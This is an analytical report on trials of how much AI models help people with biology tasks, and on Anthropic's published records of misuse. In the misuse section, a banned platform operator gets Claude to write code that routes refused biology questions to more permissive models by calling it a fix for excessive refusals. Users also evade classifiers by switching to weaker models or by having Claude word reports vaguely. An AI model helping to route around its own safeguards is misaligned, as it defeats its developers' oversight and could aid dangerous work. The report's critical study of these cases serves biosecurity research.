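A much larger effect appeared in a trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Five sets consisted of biology questions, including VCT and SecureBio's tests on pathogens and molecular biology. Another was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. The last two consisted of longer design and coding tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved.

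Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the question sets over two months. They switched between working with and without models from task to task, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the long tasks, usually one each. People with models could use several of the best from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. People without them could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

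Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which is a chance of about 18%.

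On VCT, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On the pathogen test they scored 41.3% and 10.4%, and on a task that involved designing DNA fragments, 77.8% and 16.7%. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On VCT, for example, the experts averaged about 22%. The experts did better only on routine molecular biology, where they scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and might have scored higher with more time.

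Models made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design task, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may come from finding and interpreting the right literature. But they also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

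The trial's largest weakness is that all its results on the question sets come from ten people. Each answered many questions, so they probably weren't just lucky, but another ten might use the models quite differently. Some participants had also tested language models or written prompts for them before, so even if they were novices in biology, they may not have been novices at getting answers from an AI.

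### Worse than the model alone

The trial also tested the model working alone, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who had models to help them. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while the novices scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Many participants would have done better by pasting the question into the best model and copying its answer.

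People can lose marks by rejecting good advice. Someone who took the best model's answers to the molecular biology test, rejected half of the correct ones and fixed none of the wrong ones would score about 25%, close to what the novices got. Most participants (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking works badly for people who can't recognise a right answer. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

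Having a model didn't eliminate overconfidence either. When participants with models were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models.

The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who didn't know in advance which model was best. On the pathogen test they did as well as the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%, so people can add something on some kinds of questions.

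Still, the result means that uplift depends on the user's skill with AI as well as on the model and the user's knowledge of biology. If people get better at choosing models and judging when to trust them, uplift can grow even without a new model. A trial with unskilled users will then underestimate what skilled users can do. But the result doesn't mean that a would-be attacker should simply do whatever the model says. A test supplies a clear question with a known answer, whereas people working on a real project have to work out what to ask and have no answer key to show them which answers are wrong.

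The trial may overstate how easily participants got past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in doing so. This figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. Many of the questions also looked like ordinary research, which a safeguard might let through by design.

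### What 4.7 times the odds means

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect on a task closer to laboratory work, in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

It is easy to read this as "4.7 times as likely", but what it means for a person's chances depends on how often people succeed without the model:

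| Chance with the internet alone | Chance with 4.7 times the odds | Times as likely | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances of success. When success is common, the odds ratio makes the model seem much more helpful than the ratio of the chances does. If half the people could already write a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 can't mean that 4.7 times as many could do so with the model. As with other ratios, a reader also needs the success rates to know how many more people could do the task.

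The institute uses "feasible" in a fairly definite sense. It scores AI-generated protocols out of ten with the help of language models, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It then had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. Few trials of written work include such a check.

### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic has run most of its recent trials with people who already know a lot of biology. For its April 2026 system card on Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates but no expertise in biological weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours over three days. Those testing Mythos Preview used a version without safeguards, so refusals couldn't mask its abilities, as they may have in RAND's trial.

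Twelve biologists wrote protocols using Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. The Mythos Preview protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two critical failures, and nobody wrote a complete protocol.

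Defining uplift as the difference in people's chances of success seems too harsh here. By that definition the model provided none, because every protocol would have failed with or without it. But a protocol with two fatal mistakes is closer to working than one with seven, and a colleague with the right experience might spot both. The score measures this progress up Musheno's ladder, although nobody in this trial got as far as a working protocol.

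An earlier trial shows how rough these comparisons are. Ten biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. It is hard to say whether the extra day, the choice of participants or chance made the difference, but any of them might matter as much as a new version of the model.

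Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview alone five times, with extra software tools, and the protocols it wrote averaged 4.0 critical failures. So biologists with doctorates did about as well with the model as the model did alone, whereas the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial had usually done worse.

In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. Even the best plans had technical gaps. Some participants started with ideas that couldn't work, and the model added detail without flagging the problem.

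Specialists in relevant fields did better, consistently producing largely feasible scenarios when Anthropic had them work with the model. But Anthropic also says that experts can find credible routes to catastrophe without the model, so this is weak evidence that it helped. The specialists' own ratings are better evidence. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that the model saved them meaningful time.

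Each of the five teams in the June 2026 trials for Mythos 5 had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, Anthropic found significant uplift for the seven chemists with the model over the three with only the internet. The uplift was mostly moderate, and the plans were plausible on paper but faced problems of scale that the model couldn't solve. Because the comparison group had only three people, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result a great deal.

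### When everyone has the model

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless aim. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

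Anthropic took the ranking as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but all six pairs had the model. Without similar pairs who lacked it, there is no way to tell how large the specialists' advantage was to begin with, or whether this task would have shown it. The ranking also doesn't show that generalists with a model are better than specialists with one, because generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random.

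When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialists and three generalists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, while specialists keep a modest edge because they notice small technical problems, such as that some of the crop's defences might work against each other, which the model hadn't pointed out. Two exercises with such similar results are better evidence than one, but both lack the same comparison.

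The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes a newer exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A team of phage experts produced the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another recent model.

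In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. They may be right, but people are poor judges of how they would have managed in circumstances they didn't experience, which is why trials have comparison groups. The estimates of working days have a similar weakness. They also measure time rather than quality, and a team whose plan scores 3 out of 10 is in much the same position whether the plan took two days or three weeks.

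Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that these exercises would give advance warning of a model that crossed that threshold. The doubt is reasonable, because when a plan fails from several separate mistakes, its chance of success barely changes until the last one is removed, and then it may change completely.

### What a grader can't see

The trials with novices show that 2025 models greatly helped people with little training to answer hard biology questions and write laboratory protocols. Luck doesn't explain effects this large in two separate trials. Anthropic's trials show that later models also improved the written work of trained biologists. None of these trials shows that a model has helped anyone produce a workable plan for a catastrophic weapon, and in Anthropic's trials the graders repeatedly found mistakes that would have made such a plan fail.

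Graders can score a plan too high or too low. Models produce fluent text, and in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, people with models wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists than people without. This can't earn extra marks on a multiple-choice test, but it might impress an expert judging a plan. It may also reveal who had the model, even if the researchers have hidden the names. A list of critical failures gives some protection, because the grader only has to check whether a plan contains each one. A grader may also reject an unusual design that would have worked. Anthropic admits that it couldn't test the biological designs in its Mythos 5 evaluations, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

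A trial of written work also tests only a first draft. Its participants have a couple of days, little reason to care about the outcome and no chance to learn from a failed experiment. A determined group might work for months, returning to the model after each failure and correcting critical mistakes one at a time. A short trial could therefore underestimate how much a model would help such a group. But each attempt would also require materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a written protocol tests. Anthropic says that even a perfect score on its virus task would leave a significant gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

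## How much do models help people in the laboratory?

The technician who would have smelled the contamination in the yeast student's cultures might struggle to describe the smell. Scientists call this sort of skill tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak define it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) as skills and insights that people have but find difficult to write down or teach, because they come from experience or muscle memory. If making a weapon depends heavily on such skills, a model could greatly improve someone's written plan without much improving their chance of carrying it out.

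Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think the term covers skills that differ a lot in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn to use a pipette or keep a sample sterile. Learning to run a long procedure correctly, or to recognise common problems, takes weeks to months. Working out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has documented takes years of practice. They argue that biosecurity can't rely on people's lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. As evidence that the basic skills are easy to learn, they cite the thousands of students who enter a yearly competition to engineer organisms. But most students have teachers, and someone planning an attack may have only a model and the internet.

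### Eight weeks in Cambridge

The largest test of what people can do without a teacher took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

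Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of their five tasks were core tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

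The staff told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without:

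| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the core sequence was 0.759. If the models made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the group with models about 76% of the time. The result therefore gives no sign that models helped people finish the whole sequence.

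The models may have helped with some tasks. The clearest case is growing cells, where the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is some evidence that the models helped, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck.

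Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. An analysis that accounted for this ordering estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

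Hong and colleagues combined the results using a statistical model that treats the tasks as related, so that results on each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without them. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI models helped at all.

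The same method gave an estimate of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, even though fewer people had completed it with models than without. The method draws on the better results from the separate tasks, which is reasonable if models help in similar ways throughout. But Hong and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

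### Nine successes

As with OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the models had no effect. In the Cambridge trial, the 95% confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with models cutting people's chances of success by three quarters and with models more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. If two more people with models had completed the core tasks, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the 6.6% in the group without models. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models really doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would be 73%.

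The trial was much better at ruling out the very large effect that many people had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before the results were known. The median prediction was that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, which would have meant about 21 people instead of four. The median virologist predicted 40%, and expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

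After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Thirty left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop of that size seems sensible, since the trial tested only one group of users and one generation of models, and the forecasters' definition of an outbreak also included laboratory accidents.

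### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The results for individual tasks suggest that tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than the low success rates imply. Growing human cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from someone more experienced. Yet more than half of the participants managed it with the internet alone, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching someone else do the work may replace much of this personal teaching.

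Assembling DNA was much harder. Participants first had to study the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and choose the right ones, which is desk work that a model ought to be good at. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND who had reanalysed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models reported that the models often gave wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

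Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, the original analysis recorded 56 as having ordered the correct pieces. But many had ordered several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method of joining them. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 went wrong before their manual skill could make any difference.

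Better advice would not necessarily have raised the overall success rate to 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the others would probably have failed there anyway. SecureBio has a stake in the argument, because it writes the benchmarks whose relevance the trial had put in doubt. But the notebooks record which pieces people used, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of tacit knowledge.

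Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped much better with badly written prompts than the 2025 models had. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial could show more uplift. Better models would make less difference if lack of manual skill had caused most of the failures.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study had already shown that such trials are hard to interpret. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant could attempt the three-day task twice.

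On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After the second, the totals were four with the model and three without. A chemical test confirmed that three people with the model and two without had made proinsulin. All these differences favour the model, but if the model had had no effect, random assignment would still have put at least four of the seven finishers in the model group half the time.

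The staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues were testing whether such a study was practical, and they don't treat the results as a measurement of uplift. They learned most from watching people work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

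These complaints help explain how a model can do well on a written test and still be a poor laboratory assistant. A virologist marking an answer can ignore a wrong detail about a machine, but a beginner following it may spend an hour looking for the button.

### Scientists and robots

Models have achieved more when trained scientists did the manual work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a common, harmless procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting them into bacteria. In each of five rounds, it proposed eight to ten ways of joining the DNA. Scientists tested them and reported the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to make new proposals. It also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best combination of the two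 produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

One of GPT-5's changes used two proteins together in a way OpenAI hadn't seen before in laboratory methods. But most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the bacteria, which by itself improved the results 36-fold. Many of the other promising ideas did less well when the scientists retested them.

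The 79-fold gain shows that a model can suggest useful ideas for laboratory work and improve them using results. It doesn't measure uplift, because the comparison was with the standard procedure, not with what the same scientists could have achieved in five rounds without GPT-5. The standard procedure also already worked. Getting more copies from a working method saves a scientist time and materials, but a novice usually struggles to get any correct copies at all.

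Robots might also be able to do the manual work. OpenAI's partners had a robot carry out the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The relative gain was almost the same as when human scientists did the work, 2.13-fold compared with 2.39-fold, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. In a separate test for *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The first versions contained errors, which the model fixed after receiving the error messages, and all three assemblies then worked.

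Larger automated projects have also relied on experts. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to help design and run more than 36,000 experiments in making proteins without living cells. They beat the previous best result by 40%, but Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving AI all the credit. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared and replaced its supplies, repaired some failures and interpreted some of the results. The project shows that someone can request an experiment without supplying the skill to carry it out. As Turner notes, it doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work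 there.

The most striking laboratory result of 2026, reported in *Science*, was a set of bacteriophages that researchers had designed with specialised genome models. These models learn from DNA sequences in roughly the way that a chatbot learns from text. Wong and Tee (2026), in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, wrote that scientists had "crossed an important line in biological engineering". But experts chose among the designs and tested them, so the project is evidence about what specialists can do with specialised tools. It provides little evidence about whether Claude or ChatGPT could help a beginner do the same.

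Companies publicise the experiments in which their models did well, so ordinary research may benefit less than these projects suggest. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### Are novices the right people to test?

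The Cambridge trial is strong support for the view that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. Its participants could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. In the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, models of the same generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on written biology tasks. In the Cambridge trial, the best estimate of the models' effect on a typical laboratory task was a factor of about 1.4, and there may easily have been no effect. The written scores were a very poor forecast of what novices could make.

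The trial may also have underestimated how much the same models could help people who are more skilled at using them. In a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out that its results reflect both the models' ability and the participants' skill at using them. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped diagnose the problem. All participants had received four hours of training in using models, which may not have been enough.

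People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more images. Participants with models found them less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Using the models more may therefore not have been enough. Participants may have needed to ask better questions or notice bad answers, and both are easier for someone who already knows some biology.

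That is one reason critics of the trial consider novices the wrong group to test. A trained biologist with one gap in their knowledge can ask a model about it and test the answer. If models become useful to such people first, a trial with novices will detect the danger too late.

The opposing argument is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, and a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology. The country would then have about 300 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.2 dangerous biologists. For the two groups to pose the same risk, each dangerous biologist would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each dangerous novice.

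That ratio is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. In the Cambridge trial, novices were given a laboratory, materials and a harmless virus, and about 6% completed the core tasks. They never had to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site considers this virus simpler to build than influenza, and a real attacker would also need to obtain everything without attracting attention. If these extra difficulties reduced a novice's chance to one in a million, a biologist with a one in 500 chance would be 2,000 times as likely to succeed. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't tell from the number of novices which group matters more.

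Experts also may not gain more. They start higher on Musheno's ladder, so they have less to learn from a model on routine work. They probably gain most on work at the edge of their expertise, such as combining their field with one they don't know. That is close to what Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes. The Cambridge trial is more relevant to CB-1, which concerns people with a basic technical background.

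No public laboratory trial seems to have randomly assigned experienced biologists to work with or without a model, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the Cambridge trial with 2026 models. Forecasters who had seen the original trial's results predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in such a repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how many participants had failed because they used the wrong pieces of DNA, a mistake that a newer model might have prevented.

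## What do recorded attempts at misuse show?

Participants in the Cambridge trial worked towards a harmless goal in a borrowed laboratory. Nobody can recruit real weapon-makers for such a trial, but some weapon-makers may use commercial AI models, and the companies that run the models can often read what their users typed. Unlike tests, these records might show whether anyone with a laboratory and a reason to misuse a model has tried to.

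Anthropic published some of its records of misuse on 10 September 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report covers misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and propaganda. It also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

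### Five cases

In May, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform could send requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them.

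Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Labels in the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

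Opus 5, a far more capable model, drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The user accessed it through a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The classifiers didn't intervene because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The other two scientists worked on venoms and toxins for state-supported programmes, mostly with medical aims. The classifiers hardly interfered with their work either, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these scientists were experts looking for new molecules. One told Claude to describe a toxin and a viral protein vaguely in progress reports.

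Anthropic banned the users' accounts, and in the case of the mosquito-borne virus it also alerted governments and other AI companies. It didn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, because it didn't claim that any of them meant harm and it thought naming them could endanger them.

### Vaccine research or weapons research

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes two experts who read Anthropic's account before publication and were alarmed by it. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considered them real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly using advanced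 AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Weber and Monarez both went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone intended the mosquito-borne virus as a weapon, though he found a military institution's involvement concerning. None of the five published cases identifies any of the scientists as a weapons developer.

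Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme (quoted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). He reasoned that the pathogens already cause disease in various parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement isn't proof, he added, because the US military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's connections, the source of the money, and any other signs that the country has an active programme.

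Koblentz said the scientists' efforts to hide could be a sign of secret weapons work, but the scientists could equally be ordinary researchers who wanted the best tools. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, made the same point about researchers getting around the country restrictions.

The restrictions make this evidence very weak. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get round them, so a hidden location doesn't help distinguish someone working on a weapon from someone working on a vaccine or a batch of yeast. The vague progress reports are slightly stronger evidence, since nobody needs to write vaguely to get access to Claude, but a scientist might do so to protect unpublished results or follow a secrecy rule.

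Even the scientists doing the research may not know whether it is for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them what the programme was for.

### How much Claude helped

Even if one of the five was working on a weapon, the cases would still be weak evidence of uplift, because a conversation shows what somebody asked for and what the model answered, and uplift depends on what happened next. Anthropic judged that its models gave the bird flu researcher limited help, mostly clerical. Opus 5 surely saved the researcher some time on a grant application, but a scientist with access to a high-containment laboratory has probably written others before. Nobody has published whether the application was good, whether it won funding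 or whether the experiments worked.

The cases also lack a comparison group, because Claude's conversation logs can't be used to measure how far similar scientists got in the same months without it.

None of the five cases involved Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so they aren't direct evidence about the models behind Anthropic's strongest warnings. Of all the misuse cases Anthropic described, only one involved a model of that class, and that case involved copying the model's outputs to train another model. The lack of other cases could mean that the safeguards worked, that few people tried, that some succeeded without being noticed, or that Anthropic chose other cases to describe.

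Anthropic could see more in one of its conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and dividing the work among many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. The records cover the work from the first code to a field test, but they don't show how the group would have done with other software. It had already built a simulation toolkit that doesn't need Claude.

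Hacking leaves evidence outside the AI company. Anthropic linked one user to Russian espionage that included attacks through hotel wifi, and Microsoft had already published its own account of the same method in July. Victims can also examine their own computers. But almost everything the public knows about the five biology cases comes from Anthropic.

That was a common complaint when the cases appeared. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who accused Anthropic of saying "more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic may have protected innocent scientists by withholding the names, but it also prevented outsiders from looking up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions. It argues that safe access to powerful biology models requires keeping users' data and checking who they are, and it was already doing both. But a company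 only advertising its vigilance would probably have left out that a banned operator returned within days and got Claude to write code for avoiding Claude's refusals.

### Eleven months without filters

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a failure that gave many more people unfiltered access. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites Anthropic's August risk report, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of Anthropic's contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms that hired them had no screening that could have stopped even the less expert attackers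 whom CB-1 describes.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of suspicious conversations. Anthropic therefore had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model marked as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness, and the remaining 62 came from neither group.

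Anthropic's staff read all 62, along with a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teamers, whose job gave them an excuse to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

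The search could also have missed conversations that didn't look harmful. In the September cases, Anthropic's classifiers let through the orthopoxvirus grant application and most of the work on venoms and toxins, and a model searching for harmful content might have missed them too. Anthropic could estimate how much such a search misses by having biologists write realistic test conversations, hiding them among the transcripts and counting how many the model finds.

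Even a perfect search that found nothing would reveal little about what the models can do. Suppose again that one person in a million wants to cause mass death. A group of 50,000 contractors would include 0.05 such people on average, so there would be a 95% chance that it included none. The search would therefore most likely find nothing whether the models were harmless or very dangerous.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that short conversations are as safe as Anthropic thinks. Someone stuck on a single problem may need only one good answer. That seems right for a skilled team near the end of a project, but a contractor starting from nothing would need many more.

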